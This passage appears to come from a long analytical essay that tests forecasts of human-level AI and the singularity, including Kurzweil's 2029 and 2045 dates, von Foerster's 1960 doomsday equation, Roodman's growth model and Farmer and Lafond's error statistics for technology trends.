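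Modern chips do this work with very short numbers. Nvidia launched its RTX 5080 graphics card in January 2025 at $999. By the company's specifications, it performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 1.8 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers, though the 4-bit figure relies on a shortcut that skips half the multiplications. The formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, so the card falls short by a factor of about 900 at 32 bits and 28 at 4 bits. Adjusting the $1,000 for inflation since 2000 would roughly halve both gaps, while including the cost of the rest of the computer would widen them a little. A straight-line projection from 2000 would have missed nearly all of this growth, but it was still slower than the growth predicted by the formula that produced the date.

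### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Merkle, in *Brain limits*, multiplied 10¹⁵ connections by 10 impulses per second and got 10¹⁶. The similar totals don't independently confirm each other, because Merkle assumed ten times as many connections working at a twentieth of the rate, and the two differences nearly cancel.

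Merkle also described a second approach, which is to estimate the computing needed to match the retina and scale it up by the size of the brain. This approach starts from the retina because scientists understand it relatively well. The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated from visual processing in this way and reached about 10¹⁴.

Kurzweil's own figure has come down since 2001, when he used 2 × 10¹⁶. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the requirement at about 10¹⁶ and noted that some estimates were 100 times lower. By the 2024 book he had settled on 10¹⁴. He has since written that he derived roughly 10¹⁴ for the 2005 book and gave a range up to 10¹⁶ to be conservative.

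Some critics think the true figure is far higher. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, argued that the connections between neurons process information rather than just carrying it, which would raise the figure by several orders of magnitude, and that neurons can learn even when they do not fire. He accused Kurzweil of relying on the neuroscience of 2005 and never updating, although Kurzweil did revise his estimate, lowering it.

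Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy is the most thorough attempt to estimate how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. He compared four methods and consulted more than thirty experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. That upper figure is ten million times Kurzweil's current estimate.

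Even a perfect count of operations might measure the wrong thing, because a machine could match the brain at arithmetic and still move information around more slowly. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates how fast the brain moves information, using a benchmark that times how quickly a computer follows the links in a large network. Its estimate for the brain is between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second.

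Kurzweil wrote in the 2001 essay that errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his prediction by relatively few years. This is true if computing per dollar doubles every year, because an error of a factor of 100 then shifts the date by less than seven years. If doubling takes longer, the shift is larger. The table starts from his formula's value for 2000 and shows when $1,000 of computing would match a brain, for three estimates of how much computing a brain does.

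| Doubling time | 10¹⁴ per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ per second | 10²¹ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2015 | 2023 | 2039 |
| 16 months | 2020 | 2031 | 2051 |
| 2 years | 2031 | 2046 | 2077 |
| 2.5 years | 2038 | 2057 | 2096 |

In the middle column, the distance is about 23 doublings. Doubling every year gives 2023, and doubling every two years gives 2046. Both rates seemed reasonable at the time. Bostrom used the same method in the late 1990s in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and reported that the doubling time, once two years, might by then be as short as twelve months.

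### Where 2029 comes from

Between 2001 and 2024, Kurzweil cut his estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of 200. That is between seven and eight doublings, or about ten years at the sixteen-month doubling rate. His date for human-level AI stayed at 2029, although it should have moved if hardware determined it.

Kurzweil bases 2029 on software, which he expected to be ready later than hardware. On the website for his 2005 book, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020 and called it conservative to expect working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He expected both hardware and software to be ready by the end of the 2020s. In an essay from about 2001, which he reprinted in *celebrating* (2020), he had allowed thirty years for a complete map of the brain, "possibly much sooner". In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he had predicted machines of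 human intelligence between 2020 and 2050.

In AI Impacts' reconstruction of Kurzweil's reasoning for the software date, scanning tools double their resolution every year, databases of brain scans double in size about as often, and working models follow closely behind the data. AI Impacts notes that the argument makes no comparison with hardware in years. Kurzweil could count the doublings needed for hardware because he had a target, a starting point and a rate, but for understanding the brain he had at most a rate. Nobody knows how many doublings of scanner resolution it would take to get from a picture of the brain to a theory of it, or whether resolution is the obstacle. The year 2029 is an informed judgement within his earlier range of thirty years, not a date calculated from a curve.

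### Where 2045 comes from

The date of the singularity does involve a calculation. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year adds at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's new computing is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. Kurzweil calls this the singularity.

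AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gives no reason for setting the threshold at a billionfold. He holds that doubling the planet's total intelligence within a year, as he projects for the early 2030s, would not be profound enough to count. Each thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or about thirteen years at the recent rate, so a lower threshold could put the singularity in the 2030s on the same curves. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares a year's production of hardware with a standing population of brains, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

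The pace is a more serious problem. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ per $1,000 takes thirty doublings, and Kurzweil allows roughly thirteen years, or about five months per doubling. The upper end of his range for the early 2030s corresponds to 10²⁰, which leaves twenty doublings at about eight months each. In his own later data, each doubling takes sixteen months. At that pace, computing would reach 10²⁶ around 2060 from the higher starting point and after 2070 from the lower one. His figure for the early 2030s still looks roughly attainable if one counts 4-bit arithmetic.

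Kurzweil could answer that human-level AI will speed up the trend after 2029. But the 2045 date would then depend on the size of that speedup, which nobody can measure before such an AI exists.

Kurzweil also kept the 2045 date when he redescribed the singularity as a millionfold expansion of human minds. Even if all ten billion people expanded their minds this much, starting from 10¹⁴ calculations per second each, the total would be about 10³⁰. The old threshold was 10³⁵, which is 100,000 times higher, so the new target should be reached about seventeen doublings earlier.

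### S-curves and new paradigms

A trend can also stop. The physicist Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, has long argued that nothing grows exponentially for good and that an apparent exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The usual formula is

S = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and t₀ the moment when growth reaches half the ceiling. Early on, S is almost indistinguishable from a pure exponential. When it has reached 1% of its ceiling, it lies 1% below the exponential it began by following. At 10% of the ceiling it lies 10% below, which is still invisible on a chart that spans many powers of ten. Only around the halfway point, where the exponential would be twice as high, does the difference become plain. A century of good fit therefore cannot tell us whether a ceiling exists, unless the ceiling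 is already close.

Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology follows an S-curve, including the shrinking of transistors, but he says a new method takes over each time an old one levels off. By 2001 this had happened four times in computing. In the 2020 collection, he argues that investors pay for alternatives as a method nears its limits, and that its successor is usually already in use in some niche. Transistors, for example, were used in portable radios before they replaced tubes in computers. He thinks the final limit is very far off, and the *Epilogue* (2005) to his book estimates the universe's capacity at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second.

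The recent past fits this account fairly well. Graphics processors filled a niche in video games before they became the main hardware for AI. Kurzweil had predicted that the sixth method would be massively parallel computing in three dimensions, and he was right about the parallelism. Manufacturers now also stack memory in layers, but the carbon-nanotube circuits he thought promising have not replaced silicon.

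His reply establishes less than he needs, though, because the trend stays on schedule only if each successor arrives on time. If each method delivers ten doublings in ten years and every successor comes five years late, the doubling time averages eighteen months instead of twelve, and the 23 doublings from 2000 end in 2034. A double exponential requires still more, because each S-curve in Kurzweil's cascade, as Fisher and Severini describe it, has to be steeper than the one before.

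### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil also offers evidence on a much larger scale by listing the major steps in the history of life and technology and noting that the intervals between them shrink. According to the 2001 essay, the first cells took billions of years, the spread of animal body plans in the Cambrian period took tens of millions, early stone tools and the wheel took tens of thousands, and by 2001 a major change took only a few years. The 2005 book plots the time from each such event to the next against the time before the present, and on logarithmic axes the points fall close to a straight line.

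Kurzweil's choice of events raises an obvious worry about cherry-picking, but the way people remember history could produce the straight line without it. Suppose a historian picks milestones so that each lies ten times closer to the present than the last: a billion years ago, a hundred million, ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. The gap after each event is then nine-tenths of its age, and plotting gap against age on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. A monk in the year 1000 who picked milestones the same way would have drawn the same line, ending in his own lifetime. The events also become smaller in scale as they approach the present, with the origin of cells and the spread of the World Wide Web each counted as one step.

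Critics suspected Kurzweil of picking events to suit himself, so he combined fifteen lists from other people and institutions, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. This answers that criticism, but doesn't remove the bias if all fifteen lists cover recent events in finer detail.

Kurzweil drew in part on lists that Modis had collected, but Modis interpreted them quite differently. In *Forecasting the growth of complexity and change* (2002), Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to thirteen such lists, preferred the S-curve, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. His fit also implied that we live roughly halfway through the lifetime of the universe. Data that can support both an imminent explosion and an imminent slowdown should not be treated as strong evidence for either. Human technology has surely changed faster since 1800 than it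 did in the Stone Age, but that is not enough to derive a date such as 2029 or 2045.

### The complexity brake

The best-known attack on the software premise is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of how the mind works, and that this understanding does not grow the way computing does. The more closely researchers study a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more elaborate their theories must become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

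Kurzweil replied within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. One of his arguments is that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetitive, and in the essay from about 2001 he reckons that it compresses to 23 million bytes, less than a word-processing program. Repetition in the brain simplifies the task further. He told Fortune (2013) that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, consists of some 300 million copies of one small pattern-recognising module, all running the same algorithm. He knew that this contradicted much of neuroscience, which assigns different algorithms to different regions.

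He also denied that software stands still. His reply to Allen cited a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. In that case, however, programmers knew exactly what the software had to do. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* contains replies to critics in which the general claim is more modest: software is accelerating too, but takes longer to double than hardware.

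The genome argument limits the length of the recipe, but a short recipe can still be hard to understand. Cells carry out the genome's instructions using chemistry that the genome does not spell out. Even small systems can take a long time to explain. Researchers published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, and they are still working out how those neurons produce its behaviour. On the narrow question of whether scientists would soon understand the brain, Allen and Greaves have so far been more accurate than Kurzweil. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, and the models of all its regions that Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s do not exist.

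### The route that came first

Yet AI advanced by a route that needed little of this understanding. Engineers built large neural networks, gave them enormous amounts of text and images, and adjusted the strengths of the connections until the networks performed well. *The Singularity is Nearer* describes one advantage of such networks as letting people solve problems without understanding them.

Kurzweil deserves some credit because his 2001 essay lists training massive neural networks to read the world's documents as one way of getting intelligent software. But he called reverse-engineering the brain the "most compelling scenario" and based the timetable on it. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, he will have been right about the year, but not for the main reasons he gave.

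In the 2024 book, Kurzweil gives a new account of the link between hardware and software. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the Perceptron, told him in 1964 that more layers would overcome its weaknesses, but nobody could afford the computing to test this. Kurzweil calculates that computing per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016, and networks with many layers became practical. This is a better argument for the third premise than the one from brain scanning. Progress in these systems depended mostly on cheap computing and data, rather than on the theory that Allen and Greaves assumed had to come first.

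The new argument requires a different threshold. Kurzweil asked when $1,000 would buy enough computing to run a brain, but these systems are limited by the computing needed to train them, and a company can spend as much on that as it can raise. A brain that performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second performs about 6 × 10²² in its first twenty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, roughly 300 times as many.

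AI developers can and do spend far more than $1,000 to train a system. A developer who spends $100 million reaches any given amount of computing about seventeen doublings before someone who spends $1,000, which is 22 years at sixteen months per doubling. The date when somebody trains a system of a given size therefore depends heavily on how much investors decide to spend, which a price-performance curve cannot predict.

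### From computing to everything else

The singularity is supposed to transform all of life, so Kurzweil also needs progress in general to accelerate. He says the overall pace of technical progress, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles every decade, while computing doubles every year. Measured in years of progress at the 2000 rate, a pace that doubles every ten years adds up to (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or nearly 15,000 years, over the century. He rounds this up to about 20,000 because he thinks the acceleration itself accelerates.

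Unlike transistors or calculations, progress in general can't be counted, so Kurzweil filled his 2005 book with charts of things like memory prices, internet hosts and gene databases to show that the pattern is broad. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* criticizes him for picking the technologies that fit and leaving out the many that do not. Airliners, for example, fly no faster today than they did around 1960.

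Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) makes the same objection from experience. While waiting for Kurzweil's book to arrive from the United States, the reviewer observed that his great-grandfather would have waited about six weeks for the steamship. A century later, he wrote, his own wait was the same unless he paid the price of the book again for air freight.

Kurzweil argues that nearly everything of value will become information technology. In his essay from about 2001, he says that a camera or a clock already owes its value to the knowledge in its design, since the raw materials are worth a few pennies, and that by 2030 knowledge will make up practically 100% of the value of products. He was right about books, which people can now download in seconds.

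But information's share of a product's value is different from its share of the time needed to make the product. If computers do the work that takes up a fraction s of a project's time, making them infinitely fast speeds up the project by a factor of 1/(1 − s). When s is 90%, the project can go at most ten times faster, however much computing improves. Researchers running a drug trial still have to wait to see whether the patients get better. Kurzweil relies on molecular manufacturing and on simulations of the body good enough to replace experiments to remove such delays, and each of these technologies would need its own predicted date.

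## Dates from curves that run to infinity

Kurzweil's curves for computing stay finite at every date, so he had to decide how much computing would count as a singularity before he could read off a year. Other forecasters have used curves that become infinite at a definite moment, so they did not need to choose a threshold to get a date. The most famous of these curves becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

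### How hyperbolic growth produces a date

In exponential growth, a quantity N grows by the same percentage every year. In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself rises in proportion to N, so a population that has doubled also has twice the growth rate:

dN/dt = k·N²

N = 1/(k(t₀ − t))

The second equation follows from the first if we consider 1/N. Its rate of change is −(dN/dt)/N², which equals −k, so 1/N falls in a straight line. It must reach zero at some date t₀, when N becomes infinite.

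In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half of the time that remains before the curve reaches infinity. With 64 years to go, the next doublings take 32, 16, 8 and 4 years, and infinitely many fit in before the final date, t₀. The growth rate is 1/(t₀ − t), so a hyperbolic population now growing at 2% a year would reach infinity in fifty years. The yearly increase need not be proportional to exactly N², since any power of N above 1 leads to a final date.

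The predicted date depends heavily on the chosen threshold for a double exponential like Kurzweil's, but hardly at all near the end of a hyperbola. The population formula below, for example, reaches a trillion people only about two months before it reaches a thousand trillion.

### Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*, began with animals that compete for food and space. As their numbers rise, each is less likely to survive and breed, so the population levels off in an S-curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. People, however, can communicate and form coalitions. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot suggested that a larger human population might therefore cope with nature better than a smaller one, and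 so grow faster.

To test the idea, the three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted a curve by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

An exponent of 0.99 means that growth is proportional to N^2.01, which is almost exactly the simple case above. The estimates were typically within about 7% of the curve. The table compares the formula's results with actual populations, in billions. The actual figure for 1960 comes from *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), and those for 1974 and 2022 come from *News just in*, by the mathematician Hart (2026). The other two are rounded United Nations estimates.

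| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

The exact day, 13 November 2026, was a joke. The fit gave 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, and even without that error, 2026.87 could mean any date from 12 to 16 November. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

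Von Foerster and his co-authors defended the approximate date with what looks like a record of improving accuracy. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the margin was about ten years, and they noted that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation.

That 4% measures the extrapolation in years, but it was far larger in doublings. According to the formula, the population doubled just under five times between the birth of Christ and 1958, and would double infinitely many times in the next 69 years. The margin of error also left out the risk that the population would depart from the curve, because it measured only how precisely the data fixed the curve's position.

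The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and its final section argues against letting that happen. It reasons that people already controlled most of their environment, so they did not need to wait for famine to control their numbers. They could set up a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, by cutting the birth rate to about half and the average family to slightly more than two children. The paper also lists proposals others had made, including taxes on large families and space travel, and regrets that the travellers could not be permitted to return.

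Readers have never agreed on how seriously to take von Foerster's "doomsday" article. The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that he had trained as a magician, defended the article in apparent seriousness and never wrote about demography again. *Science* returned to the article in 2026 with a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, writes that Birchenall credits the model for its originality and early successes but misses the humour. Rocha, who had discussed the article with von Foerster, thinks its purpose was to show that a fixed model is hopeless for a system that can adapt, and to urge people to act before resources ran out.

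### When and why the curve broke

The formula stayed close to the actual world population for more than thirty years. Its figures were slightly too low at first, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's figure in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. MacEachern told Newsweek that the formula began to go wrong around 1993.

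But population growth had begun to slow long before. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half. The formula requires the rate to keep rising, from 1.7% in 1968 to 3% in 1994, but the real rate in 1994 was about 1.5%. Total population that year still matched the formula almost perfectly, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed that growth had stopped accelerating 26 years earlier. The totals matched because population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, and slower growth took decades to erase that lead.

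The model depended on larger populations becoming more productive and on greater productivity leading to more surviving children. The second condition no longer holds. David Roodman explains that for most of history, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep eventually led to more people rather than richer ones. In the past century or so, people in most countries have become richer and had fewer children. Hart reports that women had an average of five children each in 1960 and now have 2.2, which is close to what the 1960 paper recommended.

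Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." This is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which advocated having fewer children, though it left open whether governments should persuade people or force them. MacEachern found a better forecast in a letter that von Foerster received the same month from a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia. She wrote that women had no real choice about pregnancy and that overpopulation would soon be under control if they did. Von Foerster replied that he agreed.

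Her explanation is incomplete, since schooling, city life and lower child mortality also reduced births, and China used coercion. Historians could not easily show that the doomsday paper helped prevent the outcome it predicted, although some warnings do have that effect. The case shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data, and even predict the next thirty, while the behaviour that produced it is already changing.

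### Henry Adams and the square root of 300

Forecasters had tried to date the limit of human progress well before 1960. Fisher and Severini trace the idea to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "law of acceleration" from how fast coal output doubled. By 1909 he had extended it to human thought, which he expected to follow "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

Adams got his dates in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* by dividing history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase would last about 17 years and the phase after it about four, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the same calculation put the limit in 2025, about a century later.

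A worse problem with the method is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so if Adams had counted in months, his electric phase would have lasted five years and ended in 1905. Repeated square roots also approach 1 rather than 0, so the phases would shorten to about a year each and continue forever. Adams got an end date only because he stopped after the third phase.

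### Milestones that point to the late 2020s

Two Russian researchers have fitted proper hyperbolas to the history of life and technology. In 2003, the physicist Alexander Panov presented an analysis of major transitions from the origin of life to the information revolution. Some years later, the historian Andrey Korotayev applied a modified version of Panov's method to the milestones Kurzweil had taken from Modis.

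The method replaces the gap between two milestones with its reciprocal. A gap of a thousand years, for example, becomes a rate of 0.001 milestones per year. In Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, the best fit to the Kurzweil list is

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

A hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates, while the best exponential accounts for 28%. A hyperbola also fits Panov's list and becomes infinite in 2027. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil printed a hyperbola in his 2005 book, a few pages from his own chart of milestones, without noticing that the two had the same shape. Kurzweil called the pattern exponential, although an exponential curve does not become infinite at any finite date.

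The ancient milestones contribute almost nothing to the agreement between 2027, 2029 and von Foerster's date. If the singularity were in 2045 instead of 2029, the interval between an event a million years ago and the singularity would change by 0.0016%, which is too small to detect in any fit. For an event in 1900, the interval would change by 12%. The date therefore depends on the few most recent milestones, whose importance is hardest to judge. A monk in the year 1000 who picked milestones at ever shorter distances from his own time would also have found an excellent hyperbola, with a singularity in or near his lifetime.

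The predicted date also depends on the method. A slide in Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017) dates the "Panov–Dyakonov singularity" to 2004 by treating each phase as 2.67 times shorter than the last. Population curves have a similar weakness. *End of the world in 2026?* offers an interactive version of von Foerster's formula and reports a reasonably good fit with doomsday around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

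Korotayev regards 2029 as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will gradually slow, rather than the date of an explosion. He sees no reason to expect, as Kurzweil does, that technology will speed up by many orders of magnitude, so someone could accept his curve completely and still reject the singularity.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to extend a hyperbolic trend into the future. He replaced population with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE, when he assumes four million people each lived on the equivalent of $400 a year, and ends in 2019.

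Economics gives a reason to expect such a series to accelerate. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each stock rises from 2 to 6 and output grows ninefold, to 36. One more round takes output to 1,764. In economist Robert Solow's standard model, technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does, and growth can settle at a steady pace. Growth loses that stability once people can invest in technology too.

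Roodman added random shocks to the model to represent events such as plagues and depressions, then ran it thousands of times. In one of twenty sample histories, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE. When the runs start from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

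Roodman does not believe that last number. He calls infinite output impossible and says that his ranges don't account for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong. When he tested the model on the past, it underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and overestimated growth after 1990. In a version without shocks, adding natural resources that the economy could use up turned the explosion into a collapse. He concludes that the long-run economy is unstable and that the range of possible futures is wide, a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2047.

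Recent growth is another reason for caution. On Roodman's trend line without shocks, output grows about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but actual output only doubled. The line requires growth of more than 6% in 2019 and more than 8% in 2026, whereas the world economy has recently grown about 3% a year.

### What a defender can answer

Defenders of these curves do not have to claim that output will become infinite. Roodman points out that a model can be accurate over a wide range and fail outside it, as classical physics does near the speed of light. The time new ideas take to spread rules out infinite output but still allows a very large and rapid rise. Slow growth since 1990 may not be decisive evidence against the curves, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

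Their best answer is that AI could restart the feedback between wealth and new ideas. Population left its curve because wealth stopped producing more people, who were the only source of new ideas. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this cancelled the singularity but that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. If a firm can get more research by buying more computers, growth no longer depends on how many children people have. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

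This is a serious argument for expecting growth to speed up, but it does not support the dates. A trend fitted to a world in which only people did research cannot be used to predict when machines will do enough of it to restore the feedback, or how long laboratories and factories will need to use the results. Someone who expects AI to cause the explosion has to estimate both, and could reasonably arrive at a date decades away from 2029 or 2047.

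## How far ahead technological trends can be projected

Von Foerster's margin of error left out the risk that population would depart from his curve. Researchers have since measured how far technological trends stray from projections, mostly using costs, which anyone can look up once the projected year arrives. Predicting that memory chips will cost a tenth of today's price by 2035 only requires projecting a measured quantity. To predict a date such as 2029 for a machine matching a person, a forecaster must also choose the value at which the quantity is high enough. Any error in that threshold adds to the error in the trend.

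### Two rules for projecting cost

Moore's law began as an observation about transistors, but forecasters apply a general version of it to any technology. In this version, cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = C·e^(−μt)

Wright's law replaces time with production. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls as a power of x, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

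cost = B·x^(−w)

Each doubling of x then cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is 20% if w is 0.32.

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, and Moore's law, which ties it to time, can both hold. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, Wright's law also makes cost fall exponentially with time, at that growth rate multiplied by Wright's exponent, and the two forecasts are identical. They diverge when production stops growing. Suppose annual output has risen by 25% a year for decades, so that cost has fallen by about 7% a year, and output then stays level. Cumulative production equals about five years of current output, so it first doubles in five years, then in another ten, then in another twenty. After those 35 years, Wright's law puts the cost at half its old level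 and Moore's law puts it at a twelfth.

The difference bears on determinism. Under Moore's law, cost falls as the calendar advances. Under Wright's law, it falls because people keep buying, and they could buy more or less. (A good fit to Wright's formula would not prove that buying causes the fall, since cheaper goods also sell in larger numbers.)

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind, and they concluded in the abstract, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), that "technological progress is forecastable". A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found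 only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one rule forecast too high, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right. Production of most technologies in these datasets grew roughly exponentially, so the data include few cases where the two rules disagree.

### How the error grows

To say how wrong a projection is likely to be, a forecaster needs a model of the errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built one and checked it on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

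y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the log cost changes by an average amount μ, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. Shocks have a lasting effect because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost. The actual cost can therefore move further and further from a trend line projected in advance.

If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and projects τ years ahead, the error in log cost has the variance

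K²(τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate, which causes an error that grows in proportion to the horizon. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. Estimating K from the same data multiplies the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which matters only when m is small.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts at horizons of up to 20 years, each from five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The shocks were correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors across nearly the whole range. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

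They then applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and gave a probability of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast for 2024 works out at 27 cents a watt. Panels actually sold for around 10 cents that year, far below the central forecast but still inside the 95% range.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Their error formula therefore applies only to technologies that are already getting cheaper. Nobody in the 1950s could have used it to predict whether nuclear power would get cheaper. Experts did no better, underestimating American nuclear costs by about a factor of three for several decades.

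### From an error in cost to an error in a date

The same mathematics works for performance per dollar, which rises as cost falls. Suppose it rises by 0.35 a year in natural logarithms, so that it doubles every two years. Suppose also that the yearly noise K is 0.15, and that a forecaster has 20 yearly changes and looks 25 years ahead. One standard deviation is then

0.15 × √(25 + 25²/20) = 0.15 × 7.5 ≈ 1.1

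That is a factor of about three in performance. The trend changes by 0.35 a year, so the error in the date is 1.1/0.35, or a little over three years. By this calculation, a forecast that performance will reach a given level in 2051 should be correct to within about three years two times out of three.

Real computing hardware is less regular. The noise of 0.15 is Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar panels. They found 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the usual type of computer memory. These products also improved faster, which shrinks the error in years, but the same calculation still gives an error of 3.6 years for transistors and 6.3 for DRAM. With correlated shocks, these rise to about five and nine years.

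Even an error of nine years would be respectable for a forecast 25 years ahead, but it covers only the date when performance reaches a stated level. If the forecaster in the example is also unsure by a factor of 100 how much performance a capability needs, that uncertainty amounts to 13 years of the trend (the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, and the trend grows by 0.35 a year). Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is 13.5 years with the trend's own error included. Uncertainty about the required performance accounts for 94% of the variance, so removing all the noise from the trend would narrow the forecast by less than half a year.

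The next table gives the standard deviation of the date, in years, for the same trend at several horizons. The horizon in the last row is far longer than those in Farmer and Lafond's main tests.

| Years ahead | Threshold known exactly | Uncertain by a factor of 10 | Uncertain by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| 25 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 14.3 |

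The last column hardly changes. With a threshold this uncertain, a capability projected to arrive in five years is almost as hard to date as one projected to arrive in fifty. A factor of 100 is a reasonable assumption, given that Kurzweil revised his own figure for the brain by a factor of 200.

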